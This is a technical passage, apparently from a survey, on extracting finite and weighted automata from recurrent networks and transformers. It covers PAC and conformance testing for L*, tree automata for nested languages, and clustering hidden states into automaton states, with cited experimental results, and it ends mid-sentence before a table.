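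The number of strings follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the hypothesis disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of the distribution. A single random string then misses the disagreement with a probability below 1 − ε, and m independent strings all miss it with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). L* may make many equivalence queries, and each one is another chance for a bad hypothesis to pass. The test therefore allows an error probability of δ/2 at the first query, δ/4 at the second and δ/2ⁱ at the i-th, which together never add up to more than δ. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ/2ⁱ and solving for m gives the sample size:

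mᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

With ε = δ = 0.01, the first query uses 530 strings and the tenth uses 1,154. Dividing δ by ten adds only 230 strings to each query, but dividing ε by ten makes every sample ten times as large.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner does not stop at an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of the distribution. This guarantee requires no access to the hidden states and no assumption that the network's language is regular. But the learner may never stop, and if a time limit ends the run, the last hypothesis has no guarantee.

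The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that supplied the strings, which the user has to choose. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), in *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*, tried several for the contest's networks, including random lengths within a range and lengths copied from the validation data. For six of the eleven networks that accept or reject strings, they obtained automata that passed the test with ε = δ = 0.01. Every string sampled in those runs had exactly 22 symbols, so the guarantee doesn't cover strings of any other length. For four others, the learner never produced an automaton that passed, and they stopped it after hours. None of the automata they submitted for the ten networks that predict the next symbol passed either.

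### How a wrong automaton passes

The test is weakest when the network accepts very few of the sampled strings. If the network accepts one in 10,000, an automaton that rejects everything agrees with it on each string with probability 0.9999. The automaton therefore passes the first test, which uses 530 strings, with probability 0.9999⁵³⁰, or about 95%. The guarantee still holds, since an error rate of 0.01% is far below the permitted 1%, but the automaton misses every string the network accepts. Detecting the error with 99% probability would take about 46,000 strings.

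L* can easily produce such an automaton. For the email network, its first table contains only the empty string and single characters. None of these is an email address, so the first hypothesis rejects everything. Random strings are almost never email addresses either, so the test is likely to accept that hypothesis.

In the TAYSIR contest, a two-state automaton from Mayr and colleagues passed the test at the first query and disagreed with the network on about one in 100,000 of the strings used for scoring. In *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) extracted an 18-state automaton from the same network, and stronger testing then produced many more counterexamples.

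Sampling from real data or from strings the network accepts makes this failure less likely, but the guaranteed error rate then applies only to the new distribution. An automaton that passes on typical inputs may still be wrong about unusual ones, including those an attacker would choose.

### Using the hypothesis to find counterexamples

Random sampling makes no use of what the learner has already found out. Conformance testing does. This branch of software testing checks whether a program behaves like a given state machine, and in extraction the hypothesis is the state machine and the network is the program. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe the classical procedure, the W-method, and extend it from deterministic automata to nondeterministic ones and to weighted automata with integer weights. In the deterministic case, each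 test string has three parts:

- an access string, which takes the hypothesis to one of its states;
- a middle part of at most k + 1 arbitrary symbols;
- a suffix from a set that tells any two states of the hypothesis apart.

The tests cover every combination. If the network passes all of them, it either agrees with the hypothesis on every string or needs more than k additional states.

The choice of k can determine whether the tests find an error, as in grammar 4, which forbids three 0s in a row. The first hypothesis in the previous section had one state and accepted everything, so its only access string and its only suffix are empty. With k = 1, the tests are the seven strings of at most two symbols. The network accepts all seven, so the wrong hypothesis passes. The correct DFA has four states, three more than the hypothesis, so k must be at least 3 to guarantee a counterexample. With k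 = 3, the tests are the 31 strings of at most four symbols, including the counterexample 000.

The number of combinations to test grows exponentially with k. The correct DFA for grammar 4 has four access strings and needs three suffixes, ε, 0 and 00, which gives 36 combinations for k = 0, about 49,000 for k = 10 and about 50 million for k = 20. For a network with 50 units, finite precision guarantees only that k is below 2¹⁶⁰⁰. Testing must assume some limit on k, because *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) notes that for any finite set of tests there is a machine that passes them all and still differs from the hypothesis. The language a network was trained on does not determine this limit. Muškardin warns that software with bugs often has more states than its specification, and the same is true of networks that have learned a language imperfectly.

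Muškardin and colleagues therefore use the random-W method, a variant that runs fewer tests. It starts a fixed number of tests from each state of the hypothesis, each with a random middle part and a randomly chosen suffix. This gives up the W-method's guarantee but still tests every known state equally often, which random strings do not. In the DFA for grammar 1, which accepts only strings of 1s, half of all random strings enter the dead state at the first symbol, and most of the rest soon follow. If the network makes a mistake after a long run of 1s, random sampling will hardly ever find it.

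To compare the two, Muškardin extracted automata from a network that had been perfect on its training and validation data for grammar 3. The table shows the size of each hypothesis and the number of strings it took to find a counterexample:

| Round | States, random sampling | Strings tried | States, random-W | Strings tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 33,929 | 5 | 1,428 |
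| 4 | 21 | 20,143 | 26 | 11 |
| 5 | 25 | 30,111 | 39 | 124 |
| 6 | 46 | none found | 257 | 12 |

The five-state automaton in round 3 is the correct DFA for the grammar, so any counterexample to it is a string that the network misclassifies. Random-W found one using about 1/24 as many strings as random sampling needed. Later counterexamples were much easier to find because random-W starts tests from each new state, and these states mark where the network departs from the grammar. The automaton reached 431 states in round 10. A PAC test with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 draws 6,685 strings at the third query, so it would probably have accepted the five-state automaton, making it look as if the network had learned the grammar.

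Muškardin also tested an automaton that had already passed a PAC test with these values of ε and δ. The network had learned balanced parentheses, up to a limited depth, with any lowercase letters in between. Random sampling found two counterexamples and then no more. Starting from the resulting automaton, random-W found further counterexamples after trying between 15 and 354 strings. The guarantee still holds, because random-W tries very different strings from those sampled. The sampled strings had 4 to 20 symbols, drawn uniformly from 26 letters and two parentheses. A string of 12 symbols contains less than one parenthesis on average, so deep nesting almost never occurs.

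A variant called transition-focus testing corrects this imbalance. At each step it usually picks a symbol that changes the hypothesis's state, and only sometimes one that doesn't. In this language only parentheses change the state, so the test strings consist mostly of parentheses. The method found its counterexamples after testing between 1 and 14 strings.

Guided testing chooses strings based on the hypothesis, so the distribution changes during learning and the PAC calculation no longer applies. When the search finds no more counterexamples, there is no error rate to report. One remedy is to add a PAC test at the end, with fresh strings from a fixed distribution. For a single final test with ε = δ = 0.01, 461 strings are enough.

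The value of the extra counterexamples depends on what the automaton is for. The larger automaton is closer to the network, but its hundreds of states make it impossible to read, and the strings that separate it from the five-state version may never occur in use. Muškardin prefers guided testing when the expected inputs are unknown, and warns that a PAC guarantee can otherwise give "a false sense of security".

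### A PAC test over trees

The PAC test also works for some languages that no DFA can recognise. *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, November 2026) uses it for visibly pushdown languages. These have nested structure, like balanced brackets, and each symbol opens a level, closes one or does neither. The paper builds on VPL*, a 2021 method by Barbot and colleagues that extracts grammars for such languages from RNNs.

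VPL* represents each string as a tree. An opening bracket becomes a node with two branches. The first holds everything up to the matching closing bracket, and the second holds that closing bracket and everything after it. A version of L* then learns a tree automaton, which works from the leaves to the root and gives each node a state based on its symbol and the states of its branches. Two states are enough for balanced brackets of any depth.

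VPL* looks for counterexamples by sampling strings and searching the network's hidden states, so it works only on RNNs whose internals are accessible. Da Silva and Yovine replace this step with a PAC test that draws random trees, using the same sample size formula as for strings. This test needs only the network's outputs, so it also works for transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state to search.

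They also found that VPL* cannot detect when the network wrongly accepts an unbalanced string. A random tree often corresponds to an unbalanced string, and VPL* records "reject" for every such tree without running the network. In the new version, the learner runs the network on these strings and uses its outputs.

The change made no difference on 15 visibly pushdown languages, where the target rejected all 24,228 unbalanced strings that the learner tested. It made a large difference on a transformer trained on balanced brackets. With the old rule, the learner stopped after 136 queries and returned the correct two-rule grammar. Anyone who saw only that grammar would conclude that the transformer had learned the language perfectly. With the new rule, the learner tested 12,001 unbalanced strings, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of them, some with too many opening brackets and others with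 too many closing ones.

These numbers do not measure how often the transformer is wrong in general, because the learner chose the strings. The PAC guarantee is also loose. Running the transformer was slow, so da Silva and Yovine set ε = δ = 0.05, which requires only 74 trees at the first query and permits disagreement on 5% of trees. This differs from 5% of strings, since many different trees correspond to the same unbalanced string. The guarantee means even less under the old rule, where about four-fifths of the queries for the 15 languages concerned unbalanced strings. VPL* fixes the answer for those strings in advance, so an automaton that rejects everything would be right on most queries.

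The new version's output is also harder to read. For the transformer, the tree automaton grew from 2 states to 53 and the grammar from 2 rules to 259, most of them unreachable or duplicates. Standard minimisation would remove such excess from a DFA, but visibly pushdown languages in general have no unique smallest automaton, and da Silva and Yovine leave shrinking the grammar to future work.

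## Building an automaton from clusters of hidden states

Compositional extraction turns groups of hidden states into automaton states. It makes no equivalence queries and always finishes, and the computation it needs depends mainly on the amount of data and the number of groups. But it never checks the finished automaton against the network, so the automaton's accuracy depends on how well the hidden states were grouped.

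### The procedure

Published versions differ in detail, but most follow these steps:

1. Run the network on a set of strings, often its training or validation data.
2. Store the hidden state after every symbol, together with the network's verdict at that point.
3. Divide the stored hidden states into groups. Each group becomes a state of the automaton, and the group that contains h₀ is the start state.
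4. For each group and each symbol, choose the next group.
5. Label each group "accept" or "reject", usually by the verdict that most of its hidden states received.
6. Minimise the automaton.

Tomita's grammar 4, which forbids three 0s in a row, again makes a convenient example. Suppose a network has learned it perfectly and processes all 32 strings of five symbols, which gives 160 moves. Suppose also that its hidden states form four groups, which match the states A to D of the correct DFA. Counting the moves gives this table:

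| From group | On 0 | On 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 47 to B | 47 to A | accept |
| B | 20 to C | 20 to A | accept |
| C | 8 to D | 8 to A | accept |
| D | 5 to D | 5 to D | reject |

Every cell has a single destination, so the table is already the correct DFA. In general, if every group has one next group per symbol and one verdict, the automaton agrees with the network on every recorded string, because it starts in the right group, each move takes it to the right group, and the last group has the right verdict. This agreement is not guaranteed for strings outside the record.

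Now suppose that the clustering puts A and B into one group, X. The network accepts in both, so the mistake is visible only in the moves. When the network reads a 0 in X, it stays in X 47 times and moves to C 20 times, but a DFA can keep only one of these moves.

### Setting the transitions

One way to choose the transitions is to pick a single hidden state to represent each group, run the network from it on every symbol, and see which group the network moves to. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the first hidden state to reach each group. One of the sample programs that Eyraud and colleagues wrote for the TAYSIR contest uses the centroid, the average of the group's members. This method needs only one network step per group and symbol, and it fills every cell of the transition table, including those for transitions absent from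 the data. But it hides conflicts between members of a group, because a single representative has only one next state for each symbol. A centroid may also be a vector that the network never produces, and nothing guarantees that the network treats it like the group's real members.

The other way is to count all the observed moves and keep the most frequent one, as Wang and colleagues did in their empirical evaluation. Counting uses all the data and reveals conflicts, but it leaves a move undefined if the data contain no example of it.

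Suppose 90 of 100 observed transitions from cluster 1 on the symbol a go to cluster 2, and the other 10 go to cluster 3. A DFA allows one transition per state and symbol, so it keeps only the transition to cluster 2. If each step had the same 10% chance of error, and the errors were independent and never corrected, the DFA's path would still be right after ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

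Real errors are rarely so simple. The network is deterministic, and its next transition depends on where in cluster 1 the hidden state lies, so the DFA gets the same strings wrong every time. The DFA can also recover from an error. In grammar 4, a 1 leads back to A from every state except D, so an earlier miscount of the 0s no longer matters.

A WFA keeps both moves, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. These weights preserve how often each move happens but not when, as group X shows. The DFA built from X keeps the loop on 0, never reaches C or D, and accepts every string. The WFA gives the loop a weight of 47/67, or 0.70, and the move to C a weight of 0.30. The network rejects 000 and accepts 00100, but the WFA has a weight of 0.51 on the rejecting state D after either string. No threshold can separate the two strings, because the grouping has already discarded the difference between them.

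### Dividing the space with a grid

Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. A hidden state with d units then falls into one of qᵈ regions. With q = 2, for example, the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0). Even at this coarsest setting, a network with 50 hidden units has 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 quadrillion) regions.

The algorithm starts in the region of h₀, feeds in each symbol, and continues only from regions it has not reached before, so it does not have to list every region. It stops when every region it has reached has a transition for every symbol. Omlin and Giles illustrate this with a two-unit network trained on grammar 4, with q = 3. The search reaches six of the nine regions, and minimisation reduces the six-state automaton to the correct DFA.

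The search is practical only if the network visits few regions, and the grid does not keep that number low because its boundaries are set without regard to the data. With q = 2, it separates 0.49 from 0.51 but groups 0.51 with 0.99. A tight cluster that straddles the boundary in ten units can occupy up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions. Wickramasinghe and colleagues name this state explosion as a drawback of quantisation.

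The user also has to choose q. Omlin and Giles extracted a DFA for each q from 2 upwards and kept the first one that classified every training string correctly. They tested this rule on a random language with a ten-state DFA. The table shows average error rates for 25 networks with eight units, each trained on 1,000 strings, and for the DFAs extracted from them:

| Model | Error on strings of 100 symbols | Error on strings of 1,000 symbols |
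|---|---|---|
| Network | 4.61% | 4.59% |
| First DFA consistent with the training set | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Other consistent DFAs, from larger q | 2.00% | 4.41% |

The first consistent DFA was also always the smallest. When the networks had only 50 training strings, its advantage over the other DFAs disappeared.

These error rates measure how accurately each model recognizes the language, not how closely the DFA matches the network. A DFA with an error rate of 0.02% cannot be a faithful copy of a network with an error rate of 4.6%. The selection rule contributes to this mismatch because it compares the DFAs with the true labels. Comparing them with the network's outputs would be better for finding the network's mistakes.

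### k-means and self-organising maps

Clustering algorithms derive the boundaries between groups of hidden states from the data. K-means, the most common one in this field, places k centres among the hidden states and assigns each state to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of the states assigned to it, and repeats the assignment and the move until the groups stop changing. The number of groups does not depend on the number of units in the network, but the user has to choose k in advance.

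A self-organising map also represents each group by a centre, but it arranges the centres on a small grid, usually two-dimensional. Each hidden state moves its nearest centre towards itself and, more weakly, that centre's neighbours on the grid. Neighbouring centres therefore come to represent similar hidden states, and people can view the map as a picture. Peter Tiňo and Jozef Šajda used such maps for extraction in 1995, as did Blanco, Delgado and Pegalajar (2000) in *Extracting rules from a (fuzzy-crisp) recurrent neural network using a self-organizing map*. The user still has to choose the size of the grid.

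Experiments by Wang and colleagues on second-order RNNs, which multiply the hidden state by the input, show how much the choice of k matters. They trained ten networks on each Tomita grammar and ran k-means with every k from 3 to 15, which gave 130 DFAs per grammar. On average, 75% of the DFAs were perfect on the test strings, ranging from 100% for grammar 1 to 50% for grammar 3. For grammar 3, k = 3 and k = 4 could not work because the smallest DFA, including its dead state, has five states. The networks had also never seen strings of fewer than three symbols, and the extracted DFA had an extra state to deal with them. For most grammars, accuracy was low and erratic when k was below 8, and much better above that.

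With other types of network, a larger k was not always enough. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared five types after flipping the labels of four training strings. The multiplicative-integration RNN classified 99% of the test strings for grammar 7 correctly, but the DFA extracted from it with k = 20 agreed with the network on only 40% of them. Agreement improved as k rose towards 30. The figures come from a single run, but they show that an accurate network can produce a very poor automaton.

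In Wang and colleagues' comparative study, extraction worked less well on harder grammars for most network types. On grammars 5 and 6, it never produced a correct DFA from the simple RNNs, LSTMs or GRUs (a common relative of the LSTM). Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) later extracted correct DFAs for both grammars from simple RNNs, using k-means with k = 20 (*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*), so the architecture cannot be the whole reason for the earlier failures. They had trained their networks on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols, whereas the earlier experiments used short strings.

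### Do nearby hidden states behave alike?

All these methods assume that nearby hidden states lead to the same behaviour. John Kolen objected in 1994 that the distance between two nearby hidden states can grow exponentially as the network reads more input. States in the same cluster, however small, may then move to different clusters on the same input, which makes the automaton look nondeterministic even though the network is deterministic.

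Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, ran the largest test of the assumption. They trained 1,416 networks of four types on 59 regular languages whose smallest automata had at most 12 states, and kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate. They then ran each network and the true automaton on the same 2,000 strings, which gave about 10,000 hidden states per network, each paired with the automaton state reached by the same prefix.

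They scored each clustering by its ambiguity, an entropy-based measure of how thoroughly a cluster mixes different automaton states. The score is 0 if all members of a cluster belong to one state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all states. For a four-state automaton, a cluster with a 90–10 split between two states scores 0.23. The table gives averages weighted by cluster size, where n is the number of states in the true automaton. DBSCAN and mean shift identify clusters as dense regions and don't need the number of clusters to be set in advance.

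| Method | Mean number of clusters | Mean ambiguity | Networks with a perfect clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, k = n | 8.5 | 0.395 | 49 (4%) |
| k-means, k = 2n | 16 | 0.200 | 209 (15%) |
| k-means, k = 4n | 33 | 0.068 | 432 (32%) |
| k-means, k = 8n | 67 | 0.018 | 783 (58%) |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5 | 99 | 0.050 | 639 (47%) |
| Mean shift, narrowest setting | 391 | 0.005 | 1,331 (99%) |

Using one cluster per DFA state almost never works. Muškardin and colleagues show a likely reason by setting a network's weights by hand so that it imitates a given DFA. The network's hidden states form a cluster for each transition rather than for each state, because they also encode the last symbol. With a two-symbol alphabet, this can double the number of clusters. When they added noise to the weights of such networks and trained them to perfect accuracy, using six times as many clusters as states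 (k = 6n) gave perfect clusterings for 90 of the 95 networks.

Mean shift has the best scores, but this is because many of its clusters are tiny. To save time, Muškardin and colleagues gave it only about 2,500 hidden states per network, and for some networks it formed more than 1,400 clusters. Most of these can have had only one or two members, and a cluster with one member is never ambiguous.

The groups usually exist, but clustering can fail to find them. When Muškardin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on hidden states labelled with their true automaton states, it separated the states perfectly for 91% of the networks. K-means does not have these labels, and its clusters can cross the boundaries between states. Even with k = 8n, the worst network had an ambiguity of 0.67.

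The comparison is somewhat unfair to clustering because it uses the true automaton as the reference, and some networks were wrong on up to a fifth of the strings. A cluster that mixes two true states may correctly reflect a network that confuses them. In the three networks the researchers followed through training, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. Among the network types, GRUs gave the clearest clusters and simple RNNs with ReLU units gave the least clear, possibly because ReLU outputs have no upper limit.

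Long strings pose a further problem. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute the errors of trained networks on long strings to unstable internal representations of the DFA states. Clusters computed from short strings may not show this instability. In the early 1990s, two groups tried to prevent it by forcing hidden states towards fixed points during training. Such networks generalised better, but Omlin and Giles suspected they would also be harder to train.

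### Merging states one pair at a time

Merrill and Tsilivis avoid choosing k by starting with far too many states and merging them. Their method first builds a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for every prefix of the sampled strings. It labels each state with the network's classification of the prefix and the corresponding hidden state. It then merges two states if they have the same classification and the cosine similarity of their hidden states exceeds 1 − κ. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, and κ is usually 0.01. The merged state keeps both states' transitions, which can create loops, so the automaton can handle strings longer than any in the sample. If the result is nondeterministic, the method converts it to a DFA using a standard procedure. Finally, it minimises the DFA.

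The small κ is justified for saturated networks, in which every unit is close to −1 or 1. If two fully saturated vectors with 100 units differ in one unit, their cosine similarity is 98/100, which is below the threshold of 0.99. So only identical vectors can merge, and identical hidden states always behave the same on later input. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that the states need not be exactly saturated. For 100 units and κ = 0.01, their condition holds if each hidden state, scaled to length 1, lies within about 0.03 of its saturated version. They did not check whether their own networks meet this condition.

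With 300 strings of ten symbols, the method found the correct DFA for Tomita grammars 1 to 6 in all five runs. For grammar 7, it succeeded in three of five runs, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. K-means with k = 20 and majority voting matched it on the first six grammars but was only 57% accurate on grammar 7, where it could produce a DFA with a single state. Merrill and Tsilivis do not explain this failure. Majority voting could cause it, as in group X, by removing the only path to a rejecting state.

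Choosing κ replaces choosing k, but a threshold that is too strict is safer than one that is too loose. For grammar 2, κ = 0.5 merged too many states and produced a DFA that accepts only the empty string. A strict threshold left many redundant states, which minimisation removed. However, a strict threshold makes the intermediate automata larger, and Merrill and Tsilivis leave larger alphabets and state spaces to future work.

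### Training compresses the state space

The networks in these experiments reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings within one or two passes through the data, but Merrill and Tsilivis trained them for about 20 more. For grammar 6, the method needed far fewer strings to extract a correct DFA after 20 passes than after two, although accuracy was the same. For grammars 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging, but before minimisation, also tended to fall during the extra training. So the hidden states kept getting simpler after accuracy had stopped improving. Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that longer training makes the weights larger, which pushes the units towards saturation.

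The parity experiment by van Rossem and Saxe provides a more detailed account of why hidden states merge. If two hidden states are close and the network already gives the right output for one, moving the other towards it also improves the other's output, because the output changes smoothly with the hidden state. Gradient descent, the usual training method, can therefore reduce the error by bringing them together. In their simplified model, two conditions must hold for the distance to shrink to zero. Every continuation in the training data must require the same output after both strings, and

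C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and m is the length of the shorter of the two strings. G, which is below 1, is the average factor by which the untrained network shrinks the distance between hidden states at each step, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture.

Because G is below 1, the right-hand side grows with m. Long strings therefore merge first, which explains why some equivalent short strings kept separate states in the parity experiment. More data and smaller initial weights also make merging more likely. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both and found a sharp boundary between two outcomes. With enough data and small enough initial weights, the network learned a finite automaton and classified strings of 100 symbols perfectly. Otherwise, it fitted the training data equally well but kept a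 separate state for each training string and did no better than chance on the long strings.

Perfect training accuracy therefore does not show that there is a small automaton to extract. Accuracy on strings much longer than the training strings is a better sign. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results for tasks based on random automata, but their model ignores noise and interactions among more than two hidden states.

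### How to recognise a bad extraction

The transition counts reveal many failures before anyone compares the automaton with the network:

| Failure | Sign | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few clusters | Many clusters split on the same symbol or contain both verdicts, and the automaton changes when k rises | Raise k |
| Too many clusters | Clusters have few members, and many transitions rest on one or two observations | Lower k or record more strings |
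| A cluster that mixes behaviours | One cluster still splits when most others no longer do | Divide that cluster only |
| A transition never observed | A cell of the table is empty | Record more strings, or feed the symbol to a member of the cluster |

A high k is usually safer than a low one, because minimisation merges duplicate states. But it merges them only if they have the same verdict and their transitions lead to equivalent states. Suppose the DFA for grammar 4 has two copies of A, and because of sparse data, one copy's transition on 0 leads back to A instead of to B. The automaton is then wrong, and it is also larger than necessary, because the copies are no longer equivalent and minimisation keeps both.

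An empty cell may mean that the move is impossible or that the data do not include it. If none of the recorded strings for grammar 4 contained 000, cluster D would not exist and C would have no move on 0. Treating the missing move as a rejection would happen to be right here, but in another language it would reject valid strings. Sending the move to the nearest existing cluster instead would make the DFA for grammar 4 accept forbidden strings. With a vocabulary of thousands of words, most cells are empty, so the rule for filling them determines much of the automaton.

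A transition table without conflicts or gaps can still be wrong about strings that weren't recorded, for example if the network's hidden states drift on longer inputs. Finding these errors requires testing new strings, and a string on which the automaton and the network disagree can also show which cluster to split.

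## Extending clustering to natural-language vocabularies

With a large vocabulary, most cells of the transition table are empty, however good the clusters are. In a WFA, these cells appear as missing rows, since each word's transition matrix has one row per cluster. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2022) estimates how many observations each matrix gets from a set of news headlines with N = 205,927 words in total and m = 20,317 different words. By Zipf's law, the i-th most common word occurs about 1/i as often as the most common one, so the median word occurs about 2N/(m ln m) times, which here is twice. With 40 clusters, such a word fills at most two of its matrix's 40 rows. All the matrices together have 812,680 rows, and 205,927 observations can fill only about a quarter of them.

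Zhang and colleagues' decision-guided method (2021) works with vocabularies of this size. It builds a WFA by clustering hidden states with k-means and counting transitions between clusters. Each cluster's final weights are the fractions of its hidden states for which the network prefers each label. The method adds three things to this standard procedure: a rule for choosing the number of clusters, a way to restore lost context, and a way to fill missing rows.

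### Choosing the number of clusters from the network's predictions

A classifier network assigns every label a probability after each word. Zhang and colleagues summarise each prediction as a pattern that lists the top few labels in order, each with the interval containing its probability. For example, after reading a third of an image of a digit, one network gave the label 7 a probability of 0.52 and the label 1 a probability of 0.41. With two labels and ten equal intervals, the pattern is "7 between 0.5 and 0.6, then 1 between 0.4 and 0.5". The program counts the different patterns in the training data and runs k-means with that many clusters.

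The user still has to choose the number of labels and the number of intervals. The rule for labels is to take enough of them for their probabilities to add up to 0.7 on average, which gave two labels for a network that sorts headlines into seven topics. With a single interval, only the order of the labels matters, so there are 7 × 6 = 42 possible patterns, and the extracted automaton has 42 states. Two intervals would allow about 84. There is no comparable rule for intervals, but Zhang and colleagues recommend more of them when the network has few outputs, and used 50 for a network that returns a single number.

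The patterns determine only the number of clusters. K-means still groups the hidden states by distance, so one cluster can contain several patterns. In *DeepCover*, Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) instead start with a random number of clusters and adjust it according to the quality of the extracted machine, measured, for instance, by whether inputs that end in the same cluster get the same label. This tests the clusters themselves, but they tried it only on images and short voice commands.

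### The matrix for the word "health"

The headline about roasted leeks from the first section, "recipes for health roasted leeks", shows how the resulting automaton works. This is the part of the matrix for "health" that covers the three states it affects most, with each state's most likely labels:

| From state | To q₀ | To q₁ | To q₂ | Most likely labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 | US 0.47, business 0.30 |
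| q₁ | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | US 0.40, business 0.29, health 0.25 |
| q₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | health 0.94, business 0.03 |

After "recipes for", q₀ has a weight of 0.89, q₁ has 0.03 and q₂ has none. Reading "health" sends 0.89 × 0.56 + 0.03 × 0.17 = 0.50 to q₁ and 0.89 × 0.42 + 0.03 × 0.83 = 0.40 to q₂. The 39 states omitted from the table held the remaining 0.08 and add about 0.04 to each, so the totals are 0.54 and 0.44. Multiplying these totals by the label probabilities and adding the results gives 0.54 × 0.25 + 0.44 × 0.94 = 0.55 for the label "health", compared with about 0.22 for US news.

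The last row shows that "health" never moves weight out of q₂. If the word were repeated immediately, q₂ would have a weight of about 0.89. The whole automaton is too large to read, with a 42 × 42 matrix for each of 17,317 words, or about 30 million weights.

### Restoring context with pairs of states

Clustering discards some of what the hidden state contains about earlier words. Zhang and colleagues recover part of it by joining each state with the states before it, as n-gram language models do with words. Suppose half the hidden states in cluster 2 came from cluster 1 and half from cluster 3, and the next word sends those from cluster 1 to cluster 4 and those from cluster 3 to cluster 5. The ordinary WFA gives both destinations a weight of 0.5, whichever cluster came before. If the automaton's states are pairs, (1, 2) and (3, 2) are different states, and each has a single destination for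 that word.

Pairs help only if the earlier clusters differ. In the previous section, group X mixed states A and B of Tomita's grammar 4. The string 11 leads to A and 10 leads to B, but both stay in X throughout. The same is true of any longer string of 1s and the string made by changing its last 1 to 0, so no history of clusters, however long, can separate A from B.

On ten SPiCe data sets, using pairs of clusters as states raised the average agreement with the network from 0.75 to 0.83, but extraction time rose from 54 to 342 seconds. Zhang and colleagues do not report results with pairs for natural language, where 42 clusters could form up to 1,764 pairs. Spreading the same observations over more states would leave even more rows empty.

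### Borrowing transitions from a similar word

When the next word never occurred in the automaton's current state in the training data, Zhang and colleagues use the row of the most similar word that did. They measure similarity by the distance between embeddings, the vectors networks use to represent words, which tend to be close together for words with related meanings. If "great" never followed "this film is" in the training data but "good" did, the automaton treats "great" like "good". The same word can have different substitutes in different states, and some may be poor matches if the state has few observed words.

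Zhang and colleagues tested this on two LSTMs. One sorts news headlines into seven topics and had 83.0% accuracy. Its data set is called QC, for question classification, although it contains headlines. The other detects toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages and had 90.4% accuracy. The alternative to borrowing was a uniform row, which spreads the weight evenly over all states. Agreement is the share of test texts for which the automaton and the network choose the same label:

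| Task | Different words | What k-means clustered | Agreement, borrowed rows | Agreement, uniform rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 17,317 | hidden states | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Headlines | 17,317 | output probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Toxic comments | 24,806 | hidden states | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Toxic comments | 24,806 | output probabilities | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Borrowing matters more for the headlines, where the automaton agrees with the network only half the time if uniform rows are used. Borrowing is also slower, because the program has to compare embeddings whenever a row is missing. With hidden-state clusters, the headlines took 256 seconds instead of 8, and the comments took 510 instead of 17. When rows are borrowed, clustering the output probabilities instead of the hidden states lowers agreement by only two or three percentage points, so the method is also usable when the hidden states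 are inaccessible.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with weighted L* on smaller alphabets, but weighted L* did not scale to either of these tasks. The clustering method did, though its automata only roughly approximate the networks. At an agreement of 0.77, the automaton and the network disagree on about 1,840 of the 8,000 test headlines, while the network misclassifies only about 1,360. Someone who uses this automaton to look for the network's errors would therefore find many disagreements that come from the extraction.

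### Filling the empty rows in advance

Wei and colleagues fill every missing row before the automaton is used, which avoids the search for similar words. They cluster the network's output probabilities, so each cluster has an average label distribution. Clusters with similar averages probably have similar transitions for the same word. When a cluster lacks a row for a word, the method therefore sums the word's transition counts from the other clusters, giving more weight to those with similar averages. Each weight is e^(−d), where d is the distance between the two clusters' averages.

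The missing row gives this estimate a weight of only β and assigns the remaining 1 − β to staying in the current cluster, because many words hardly affect the classification. In an example from the paper, a word has been observed four times in cluster 1, with one transition to cluster 1 and three to cluster 2, and twice in cluster 2, with one transition to cluster 1 and one to cluster 2. It has never been observed in cluster 3. If cluster 1 has twice the weight of cluster 2, the combined counts are 2 × (1, 3, 0) + (1, 1, 0) = (3, 7, 0), which normalize to (0.3, 0.7, 0). With β = 0.5, the row for cluster 3 is (0.15, 0.35, 0.5).

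To preserve context, Wei and colleagues keep a fraction α of the weight where it was at every word, even if the word's row is not missing. With α = 0.2, the new row becomes (0.12, 0.28, 0.6). The effect of each word shrinks by a factor of α with every later word. With α = 0.4, the latest word determines 0.6 of the weight, the one before it 0.24, and the one before that 0.096. Unlike pairs, this method needs no additional states. However, the memory fades at the same rate for every word, whereas an LSTM can retain one important word and forget the next.

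The last step is to record more transitions. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, an expanded version of the earlier paper, create new sentences by replacing each word, with probability 0.4, with one of its five nearest neighbours in embedding space. Each remaining word has a probability of 0.2 of becoming a placeholder for unknown words. They run the network on these sentences, which produces observations for rare words and for the placeholder. The table shows the agreement as they added each step, using 40 clusters for the headlines and 20 for the comments:

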